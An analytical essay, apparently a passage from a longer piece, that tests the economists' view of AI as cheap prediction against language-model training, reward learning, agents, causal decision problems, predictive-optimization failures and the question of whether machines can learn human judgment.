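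If this is right, cheap prediction should do the most damage to jobs where one prediction is most of the work and nobody has to approve the result, such as transcription and much routine translation and customer service. In content moderation, Mousa reports that machines already make 94% of decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. Those percentages don't measure job losses, because the platforms may never have hired people to make most of those decisions.

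The truck driver and the transcriber are also reasons to be cautious about the economists' early finding that few start-ups in their own programme, the Creative Destruction Lab, clearly replaced workers. The lab pays Gans, its chief economist, as he and Goldfarb disclose. Young, science-based companies are a poor sample of the organisations that automate work. The programme would not have included Rio Tinto or Google, which had the money and the reason to remove drivers from vehicles.

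## Is prediction still the right description of generative AI and agents?

The machines in the economists' models mostly produce estimates, such as the chance that a card payment is fraudulent or that a mass is cancer. ChatGPT writes essays and coding agents build software, which looks like a different kind of work. In *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (November 2024), Agrawal and colleagues argue that tools that write and draw are prediction engines underneath, so the companies that use them still need relevant data and good judgment. Gans says much the same in the UX Magazine interview *What AI as Cheap Prediction Means for Enterprise*, but admits that what prediction could do with language went "beyond anyone's wildest expectations".

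The label describes the first stage of a language model's training exactly. The later stages are harder to fit.

### Predicting the next word

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses them to assign a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. DeLong's *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet* describes the result as a kind of average of the words that followed similar passages in the training text.

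Suppose the text so far is "17 × 24 =". The right answer is 408, but suppose that people who wrote out this sum got it right 80% of the time and otherwise put 398. During training, the model pays a penalty of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the answer that actually appeared. If it gives 408 a probability of *q* and 398 the rest, its average penalty is

$$-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q)$$

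This is lowest when *q* is 0.8, so the best predictor of the text gets the sum wrong a fifth of the time. A real model can use clues from the rest of the page, such as whether it is a textbook or a pupil's homework, but it is still trained to predict whatever the writer wrote.

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) put the training data of the latest models in early 2024 at about 13 trillion tokens. Someone reading 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 164,000 years to read it.

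### Training by reward

Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 then go through reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the score for the sum is 1 for 408 and 0 for anything else, the average score is *q*, which is highest when *q* is 1, so the model is now trained to give the right answer rather than to match what people wrote.

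*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) isolates this difference by training a small model from scratch to tell whether a string of 50 ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. When few of the training examples showed the intermediate steps, a model trained only to predict text failed on strings it had not seen. The same model succeeded on such strings after reward training was added.

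Suppose, for example, that 10% of a model's answers show their working and are always right, while the other 90% are guesses and are right half the time. If the model is then trained to imitate only its right answers, the share that show working rises to 18% after one round and 78% after five. The model could already produce both kinds of answer, but their proportions no longer match those in the text people wrote.

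Reward training still depends on prediction because it can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes next-token prediction as setting the starting point for the reward stage. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) combines prediction with reward training. The model writes out its reasoning before guessing the next token of an ordinary document, and it earns a reward of 1 if the guess matches and 0 if it doesn't.

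Somebody still has to choose the reward, which in the economists' terms is a payoff. Waymo's engineers did something similar when they added penalties for crashing to a network that had learned by imitation. "Prediction plus judgment" therefore fairly describes a reward-trained model, but people now exercise judgment during training as well as when they use the output.

### Acting over many steps

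An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the commands it writes. The model writes a command, such as one that runs a program's tests. The software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model then predicts what to write next. A long task may take hundreds of these rounds.

If each round had a 99% chance of going right and no mistake could be undone, a 100-round job would succeed only 37% of the time. Errors accumulated in the same way in cars trained by imitation. But an agent can often see that a test has failed and try again. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, the success rate rises to 90%. Reward training helps because the model practises in situations created by its own mistakes, which are rare in human-written text.

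METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures progress on long tasks with a "time horizon". Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines this as the time people need to complete software tasks at which an AI succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

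However, the time people need for a task is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, so the recent growth is more impressive than the early growth.

The models did much worse on tasks where a computer could not check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article links these weaknesses to reward training, which works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt.

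### Does the label rule anything out?

By late 2026, AI had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and computers had checked the proofs step by step. A proof can be called a prediction because it is new information produced from information people already had. So can a letter, a business plan or a piece of music. If prediction means "filling in missing information", it is hard to name any mental work that doesn't count, so we can't use the term to work out what AI will be good at.

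The economists' definition covers only statistical prediction, so it excludes programs that check proofs, just as it excludes pocket calculators. A proof checker applies fixed rules and gives a certain answer, so it has more in common with the AI of the 1960s than with a prediction machine. An AI that finds checked proofs combines a statistical model that proposes steps with a proof checker that rejects the bad ones.

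In the models of the doctor and the maintenance manager, the value of a prediction depends heavily on how often it is right. A poor success rate matters much less when there is a cheap and reliable way to check the results. If each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 3,000 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. To judge whether AI can take over a piece of work, a company may learn more by asking how cheaply it can check the result than whether the work is a prediction problem.

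### What Goldfarb thinks the book missed

Goldfarb partly agrees. In the Justified Posteriors interview, he says that *Prediction Machines* had three ideas: prediction is getting cheap, people find unexpected uses for things that get cheap, and the complements of prediction gain value. For several years the economists and their readers concentrated on the first and third. They told managers to list their organisation's prediction problems, then work out what data and judgment each one needed. Goldfarb now thinks that the unexpected uses were "maybe the biggest" idea, and that people today don't think about using AI by listing prediction problems.

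Language and coding, which Goldfarb had not expected so soon, are the clearest examples of such uses, though the book did discuss machine translation. When the economists imagined extremely good prediction, they thought of Amazon sending people goods before they ordered them and letting them return what they didn't need. Gans explains in the UX Magazine interview that the main obstacle is rebuilding Amazon's logistics, and that people may not want this anyway. Gans has also co-founded All Day TA, whose software answers students' questions in place of their professor. Students turned out to have thousands of questions that no professor would have had time for, and few universities would have considered answering them a prediction problem in 2018.

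The arithmetic analogy covers all this well, since computers do only arithmetic and yet people use them for music and mail. But it explains new uses of AI only after they appear. Anyone who believed in 2018 that cheap prediction would have surprising uses still had no way to tell that AI would write code before it drove trucks.

Generative AI has also complicated the claim about data. Goldfarb says that in the first stage of training a large model, one piece of text is about as good as another and developers need more of it. Data matter more in the later stages. For companies that only use such models, one of the interviewers, Andrey Fradkin, thinks that training a weaker model on their own data has usually been a worse choice than buying a stronger one. This partly conflicts with the 2024 article's advice about data, though a company still has to give the model the facts of each case.

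The claim about judgment holds up better. Goldfarb describes the head of AI at a large healthcare organisation who used to build tools. Now twenty or more people offer one each week, and the job is to choose one or two. That requires knowing which decisions the staff are willing to hand over and who could block a change. Goldfarb advises managers to decide which outcomes they care about before meeting a vendor, because otherwise the vendor will persuade them to want whatever its product delivers.

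### Umbrellas and rain dances

An older criticism is that even a perfect prediction may not be enough to decide what to do. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two people. One sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella, so they need only the chance of rain. The other faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, so they need to know whether dancing causes rain. A weather forecast doesn't contain that information.

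Let π be the payoff, *X*₀ the action and *Y* the outcome, which here is rain. Changing the action changes the payoff by

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The first term is the direct value of the action. It depends on *Y*, since an umbrella is useful only if it rains, so choosing well requires a prediction. The last factor is how much the action changes the outcome, which is a causal question. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so that factor is zero and prediction is enough. A rain dance has no direct value, so only the causal part is left.

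In the economists' formal models, the state of the world is settled before anyone acts, so every problem is like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. Their 2016 example of a patient in pain is different because the doctor also needs to predict what each treatment would do, and hospital records can mislead badly about that. If doctors give one treatment mainly to the sickest patients, the people who receive it can die more often even if it is the better treatment. Agrawal and colleagues wrote in 2018 that machine learning "does not establish causal relationships", so by their own account it can supply only part of what the doctor needs.

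Kleinberg and colleagues reply that umbrella problems are common and that economists have neglected them. Their main example is hip and knee replacement, which takes months to recover from and is futile for someone who will soon die of something else. They trained a model on the insurance claims of 65,395 older Americans who had the operation and tested it on 32,695 others. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% died between one and twelve months after surgery. Giving their operations to other eligible patients with a typical risk would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for about 38,500 people who would have lived, or nearly four for each futile operation avoided. Deciding whether to make this change therefore requires a judgment about payoffs as well as a prediction of who will die.

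In *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot* (Chipman 2017), the economist Susan Athey points out that predicting who will die doesn't show who would benefit most from a new hip, which she thinks is the harder problem. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They found that physical therapy, injections and doctor visits for joint pain were about as common among high-risk patients as among the rest, so the high-risk patients did not seem to need the operation more, though these are only rough signs of benefit.

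Businesses run into the same gap when they try to keep customers. A discount might cut one customer's chance of leaving from 90% to 88% and another's from 40% to 10%. A company that ranks customers by risk gives the discount to the first, though it would do much more to keep the second. Athey cites a firm that measured the effect of its offers and found only a 50% overlap between the customers most likely to leave and those the offers influenced most. *Beyond prediction*, her 2017 article in *Science* on which Chipman's piece is based, includes such cases among the "gaps between making a prediction and making a decision".

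An experiment can fill that gap in a way that more data of the same kind can't. Reward training weakens the criticism because it lets an agent run experiments. An agent that changes a line of code and runs the tests learns what its change caused, because it made the change itself. Where trials are cheap and quick, as in software, machines can collect huge amounts of causal evidence. The criticism still holds where trials are expensive, slow or impossible in practice. Athey's example of an impossible one is raising and lowering the minimum wage thousands of times to see what happens to employment.

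Goldfarb accepts that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so predicting it requires some model of how the world works. Fradkin objected in the interview that people have the same problem. Goldfarb agreed and suspects that language models learn such a model from their training text, but knows of no rigorous work on the question.

### Beliefs that run against the data

Felin and Holweg, who write about strategy and management, object more broadly that data describe only the past, while *Prediction Machines*, in their summary, presents a chain from data to information to prediction to decision. Their example is flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly and concluded that people never would. The physicist Lord Kelvin also had no faith in human flight. The Wright brothers knew about the earlier failures, but they had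 a theory that flight required lift, propulsion and steering. They built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes and found that an earlier pioneer's figures overstated lift. The existing evidence didn't support their belief that people could fly, but that belief led them to produce better evidence.

Felin and Holweg call this a data-belief asymmetry and argue that AI can't have one, because a model's training text contains only what people have already written. The proofs of 2026 refute their 2024 claim that a language model cannot "generate new knowledge or solve new problems". Their argument assumed a model that learns only from text, but a reward-trained model also learns from the results of its own attempts. A model that writes proofs gets those results from a proof checker, as the Wright brothers got theirs from a wind tunnel.

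The economists could also reply that the Wright brothers were making predictions all along, about which wing would lift best. Whether flight was worth attempting depended on the payoff as well as the odds. An attempt with a 1% chance of success is a good bet if success is worth 1,000 times the cost, so Kelvin and the Wrights could have agreed on the odds and still behaved differently. Felin and Holweg concede that they chose an example in which the belief turned out to be correct, and that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are ahead of their time and which are delusions.

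Felin and Holweg's criticism still applies to choosing what to try. The Wrights' most valuable step was arguably deciding that lift, propulsion and steering were the problems to solve. METR's task of inventing a useful new test for AI also requires this kind of choice, and the models failed at it. Felin and Holweg also make a point about competition that holds however capable AI is. If every firm in an industry buys the same predictions, acting on those predictions gives no firm an advantage. To gain one, a firm needs a view of its market that its rivals don't share.

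### People who respond to the prediction

Applicants and fraudsters respond to the software that judges them, whereas the weather doesn't change when people carry umbrellas. Prat points out that a bank training a fraud detector assumes future transactions will resemble past ones, but the people behind those transactions are adapting to the detector. In university admissions, an industry of consultants tries to work out what the admissions office rewards.

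Suppose 20% of applicants list debating as a hobby, and 80% of them go on to get good grades, compared with 50% of everyone else. Software would reasonably favour debaters. Once applicants learn this and all of them list debating, only 56% of those who list it will get good grades, and the university can no longer use the entry to predict grades. Prat proposes modelling how people choose, so that the university can work out their response before it changes the rule. Such a model has to rest partly on theory, so Prat's position is close to Felin and Holweg's.

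Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, extend such worries into a case against "predictive optimization", their term for software that uses a prediction about a person's future to make a decision about that person. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples, and examined eight closely, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection. They conclude that people should treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids seven common flaws. *AI cannot predict the future*, from AI as Normal Technology, turns the flaws into 27 questions for developers and campaigners to ask.

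One flaw is gaming. A proposed score for allocating donated kidneys favoured patients who would live longest after a transplant. This gave people with kidney disease less reason to look after their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed young would have a better chance of a new one. Another flaw is that the decision can change the outcome. Setting a higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, so a risk score calculated beforehand can be out of date as soon as a judge acts on it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), by Liu, Raji and colleagues including Wang and Kapoor, examines this mismatch between systems built to predict and decisions that intervene in people's lives.

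The predictions themselves can also be flawed. Optum, a health company, used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how much care they needed, which understates the needs of people who have trouble getting treatment. Epic, a hospital software company, claimed that its sepsis prediction tool scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance, but a 2021 study found a score of 0.63.

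The economists could accept nearly all of this. They already treat the choice of target as judgment, and a weak prediction is worth little in their models. They could add that an algorithm should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide. At the same release rates, the bail algorithm that Angelova and colleagues studied did better than about 90% of the judges, so the limits of prediction are not enough reason to reject it. Wang and colleagues reply in the 2024 version of their paper that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", because its flaws undermine the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers advertise.

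Their objection about appeals is the hardest to fit into the prediction-machine view. In 2013 the Netherlands began using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. The tax office wrongly accused 30,000 parents, some of whom ended up owing hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the accusations rested on incorrect data, and the parents had no way to contest them. The scandal brought down the government. In the economists' models, the payoff belongs to whoever makes the decision, so the harm to a wrongly accused parent counts only as far as the tax office chooses to count it. A right of appeal gives the parent a say in the decision, but it takes staff time, which reduces the savings that made the software attractive.

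## Can judgment itself be predicted?

Agrawal and colleagues expect people to keep valuable work because cheaper prediction makes judgment more useful. That helps workers only if machines can't also supply the judgment. In 2018 and 2019, the economists assumed machines couldn't, but they also described how that could change.

### The human-only assumption

The mathematics works without the assumption that only humans can do judgment. In the formal models, judgment is a number, such as the chance of spotting a hidden cost, and the formulas are the same whether a person or a program has the skill. The economists add the assumption when they turn a result about judgment into a forecast about people. In a footnote to *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal and colleagues say that if readers take the results as a statement about human advantage, "we assume that only humans can do judgment".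 They reasoned that an AI could work out what a person values only through simple experiments in closed settings.

In their 2018 paper with the safe and risky actions, Agrawal and colleagues call judgment "uniquely human", but only "at the moment". They define judgment as an intervention that nobody can describe, since anything describable could become part of the machine's prediction. In the conclusion, they admit that this definition works only if nothing changes over time. Each time a doctor overrules the machine because of a hidden drawback, the machine gets another example to learn from. With enough examples, it can infer when such drawbacks arise and stop recommending the risky action in similar cases, so prediction replaces that piece of judgment.

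A company could deliberately speed this up. People show that they can spot hidden costs when the machine gives them a reason to take a risk, so designers might make it give predictions more often. At other times, designers might withhold predictions to see which opportunities people spot without help.

### What choices reveal

Suppose a bank's software shows a reviewer the chance *p* that a card payment is fraudulent, and the reviewer approves or refuses it. Approving a fraud costs the bank the full payment, *L*. Refusing an honest customer costs an unknown amount, *C*, in lost business and goodwill. Approving is the better choice when

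$$pL < (1-p)\,C$$

If the reviewer approves $180 payments up to a fraud risk of 10% and refuses them above it, the two sides must be equal at 10%. That makes *C* $20, a figure the reviewer may never have thought about. The software can now make decisions it has no examples of, such as refusing a $980 payment whenever the risk is above 2%. A program that only copied the reviewer's choices on $180 payments could not find that cut-off.

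This works only if the reviewer believes the software's probabilities. If the reviewer thinks the true risk is double the software's estimate, the same choices imply that *C* is $45. Rust faced the same problem in studying Harold Zurcher's decisions to replace bus engines.

The $20 is also the reviewer's estimate, which may be wrong. Prat asks what it costs a bank, in the long term, to approve a fraud or offend an honest customer. If nobody at the bank knows, its records of past decisions can't reveal it. Prat argues that judgment is a different kind of problem from prediction, and that analysing big data cannot solve it. Goldfarb recalls Prat's comment as making the opposite point, that with enough data a machine can learn to predict judgment. Both claims can be true, because a machine might predict exactly what a university president would decide without anyone knowing whether the decision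 was good for the university.

### Training on people's preferences

Developers of language models already learn payoffs from choices on a large scale. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that explains the choices. The standard formula is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

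If three out of four people prefer answer A, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is log 3, or about 1.1. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers that score highly. The reward in this training is a prediction of what people would prefer.

A reward model that gives each answer a single score hides disagreement among raters. If three people in four like short answers, it scores short answers higher for everyone, including the fourth person. Some developers first reduce the ratings to a majority vote, which treats a three-to-one split as unanimous. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares both methods with reward models that also estimate how much raters disagree.

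### Crowds, individuals and editors

Models are better at predicting the choices of people in general than those of a particular person. Binz and colleagues built Centaur by training Meta's Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games and memory tests. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur matched human behaviour better than the original Llama and existing psychological models did, even in some tasks outside its training data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that anyone interpreting such results needs to look closely at the training data.

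Other researchers build "digital twins" by giving a language model detailed information about one person and asking it to answer as that person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that the detail helps, but the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's is only about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. An earlier study found a much higher figure because it compared answers across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by reproducing preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as preferring holidays to dental work. To predict which customers will buy a product, a company needs to know how people differ on the same question.

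*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes a similar point about personality tests. If most people score between 3 and 4 out of 5, a model that always predicts 3.5 will have a small average error without distinguishing one person from another. Most models in the study stayed close to such general expectations, and GPT-4 was the clearest exception.

Models are also poor at judging which answer suits a particular user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores correlated at only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised answers. These were small models, but much larger ones such as GPT-5.4 did about as well. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, so part of the problem may be that there is no shared standard to learn.

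This matters more to a doctor, who has to notice what is unusual about one patient, than to a bank, which wants one policy for all its customers.

The strongest evidence that machines can learn professional judgment comes from academic publishing. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained language models to predict whether an idea had ended up in a top, strong, fair or weak journal. The models were given only the research question and the theory. In management research, the best one was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time. Eleven leading AI models without this training averaged 31.1%, even with instructions based on experts' criteria.

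The comparison gave the trained model an advantage. It had trained on 4,479 examples of this exact task, while each idea had only about three expert ratings. Editors normally read the methods and results as well as the idea. Answers were scored against where the paper had appeared, which isn't the same as whether the idea was good, so the model learned to predict a profession's decisions, including its mistakes. Even so, it is hard to argue that machines can't make this kind of judgment, and training one of the models cost about $10 per field.

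### Do the limits hold?

Agrawal and colleagues gave several reasons in 2018 why machines might not learn judgment fully, and Goldfarb has since added others. One is that important decisions are rare. Closing a factory is a better example than theirs, presidential elections, where the difficulty is predicting who will win. Gong and colleagues needed between about 2,000 and 5,600 examples per field, and no company has closed that many factories. Centaur's success on unfamiliar tasks suggests that a machine may not need examples of the exact decision, although choices in a laboratory game may be a poor guide to choices that put thousands of people out of work. Executives also have few examples to learn from, so their judgment may be unreliable too.

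Goldfarb also points out that tastes change. Gong and colleagues report that their results in management hold up over time, but academic standards probably change more slowly than clothing fashions. Retraining costs only $10 each time. It is harder to make sure that people keep making some of the choices themselves, which they need to do to give the machine new examples of what they want.

Nobody sees the results of the option they turned down. Preference training partly avoids this problem because the rater sees both answers, but a rater comparing two pieces of medical advice still doesn't see which one would have made the patient better. The journal records have a bigger gap because they omit ideas that no journal published, so a machine trained on them can't detect that a whole profession has been rejecting good work.

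Unstated goals look like less of an obstacle to predicting judgment than Goldfarb suggests. In the interview with Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb says much of what people want is implicit, and machines may or may not be able to infer it. In the journal study, written criteria helped the leading models very little, but thousands of past decisions helped small models a lot. The editors' choices reflected standards they couldn't put into words. Learning from past decisions requires a record of them, which most companies don't keep for their most important decisions.

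The 2018 paper adds that people may refuse to help train the machine. Workers have a reason to sabotage training if the machine will replace them, and customers may keep their information private. Gong and colleagues didn't need editors to cooperate because the journals' decisions were already public. Privacy is also getting harder to protect. Goldfarb describes a model, written with Catherine Tucker and others, in which companies use data from people who share everything to learn how shopping habits relate to religion or intelligence. Anyone who wants to hide those things then has to hide their shopping too, so people end up sharing everything or nothing.

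Legal responsibility limits automation in a different way. Goldfarb argues that some person remains responsible for what an AI does, because people decided how to build and use it. This would be true even if the AI predicted human judgment perfectly. The law can therefore protect a job without protecting the value of the skill, as may already be happening with American radiologists.

### Moving up the stack

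Seth Benzell, one of the interviewers, asked Goldfarb whether AI would eventually make every decision or whether people would keep moving to higher levels of judgment. Goldfarb accepted that a machine with enough data can learn to predict judgment, and said he expected people to "move up the stack" when it does.

Benzell offered a test case in which software that controls a garden sprinkler detects people carrying umbrellas, wrongly infers that it is raining and leaves the plants dry. The people are protesters. Goldfarb called this a failure of prediction. Judgment, in his account, is deciding whether dead plants are bad enough to justify going outside to check, or running the sprinkler every day as a precaution. Fradkin, the other interviewer, replied that a modern model could look up the weather forecast and may already have the judgment to decide how much checking is worthwhile. Goldfarb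 answered that every model will still be wrong sometimes, and that someone must decide whether to behave differently when it errs once in 10,000 cases rather than once in a million.

Fradkin's objection is stronger. How much to spend on avoiding an error depends on how bad the error is. That is a payoff, like the harm of offending a cardholder, so a machine could learn it from people's choices in the same way. Goldfarb does identify a limit to what machines can take over: if they exist to serve people, they will always need people to tell them what they want. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that people will still have jobs, since having preferences isn't paid work.

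Choosing an AI supplier is Goldfarb's main example of higher-level judgment. A company that buys a model leaves many decisions about what matters to the model's developer. For a chatbot, these include whose preferences to collect and how to combine them. The company still decides which supplier to use, how much to adjust the model's output, and in what way. Goldfarb acknowledges that this delegation gives a small number of developers extraordinary power, because their judgment spreads to everyone who uses their models.

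When Goldfarb described the healthcare executive who now chooses AI tools instead of building them, Benzell said this sounded like a good job for an AI. Goldfarb agreed that was possible in principle but thought it was a long way off, because the job depends on knowing the people in the organisation. The example also doesn't show how many people can make this move, since an organisation needs far fewer people to choose tools than to build them.

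### Spotting, choosing and carrying out

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* is more precise about which abilities gain value, because it separates spotting improvements from payoff judgment and practical skill. In the version that Agrawal and colleagues use to study wages, each improvement is worth

$$M = \frac{\alpha^2\Delta^2 s}{4} + \frac{\theta}{s}$$

after subtracting the worker's effort. Here α is payoff judgment (knowing what to do with a result), Δ is the value of a successful improvement, *s* is skill and θ is the quality of the tool. The first term is what the worker achieves without the tool. The second is the effort the tool saves, which is greater for less skilled workers.

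Suppose αΔ is 4, θ is 0.2, and two workers have skills of 0.5 and 0.25. Without the tool, an improvement is worth 2 to the more skilled worker and 1 to the less skilled one. With the tool, it is worth 2.4 and 1.8. A worker who sees the next improvement 80% of the time makes four improvements on average, and one who sees it half the time makes one.

| Skill | Chance of seeing the next improvement | Total without the tool | Total with the tool | Gain |
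|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 8.0 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| High | 50% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Low | 80% | 4.0 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Low | 50% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The tool helps workers most when they can see what needs improving but are slow at doing it. In this version, payoff judgment raises everyone's total but doesn't change the gain from the tool, because α isn't in the second term.

Some evidence supports the distinction. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen contestants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved their rebuttals and the quality of their arguments. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as skill and the other improvements as judgment, though the experiment didn't measure either directly. They also cite Teodoridis's 2018 study of Microsoft's Kinect, a cheap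 motion-sensing camera that made machine vision available to researchers in other fields. Machine-vision specialists then published less, and generalists who could see uses for the camera benefited more.

In the 2025 model, judgment is no longer limited to people, but the economists assume that an automated system's judgment is never better than a person's. Their argument that better tools make full automation less attractive depends on the system's judgment being worse. In the earlier example, a system that saw the next improvement 70% of the time had to gain 71% more from each one to match a person who saw it 80% of the time. If the system learned from examples and reached 78%, it would need to gain only 13% more. At 82%, it would come out ahead even if it gained slightly less from each one.

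Machines still seem to be much worse at finding opportunities than at choosing among them. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing and had them write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with papers researchers published in 2026. On a scale where 100% is how closely the human papers resemble one another, the agents' ideas scored 18%. The agents often picked the same problems as people but rarely the same ways of solving them.

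An idea that no researcher pursued could be an opportunity that everyone missed. Zhong and colleagues tested this by having experts rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and the proposals that matched no human paper received the lowest ratings. But the models they tested included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

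Training may also narrow the gap. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned from citations to pick the better of two papers. Its choices were then used to train a second model to propose ideas, which were rated higher for potential impact than the comparison models' ideas. Citations are a flawed measure of quality, since they depend partly on a journal's prestige. But if the result holds up, a model that learns to choose between ideas can also help train one that proposes them.
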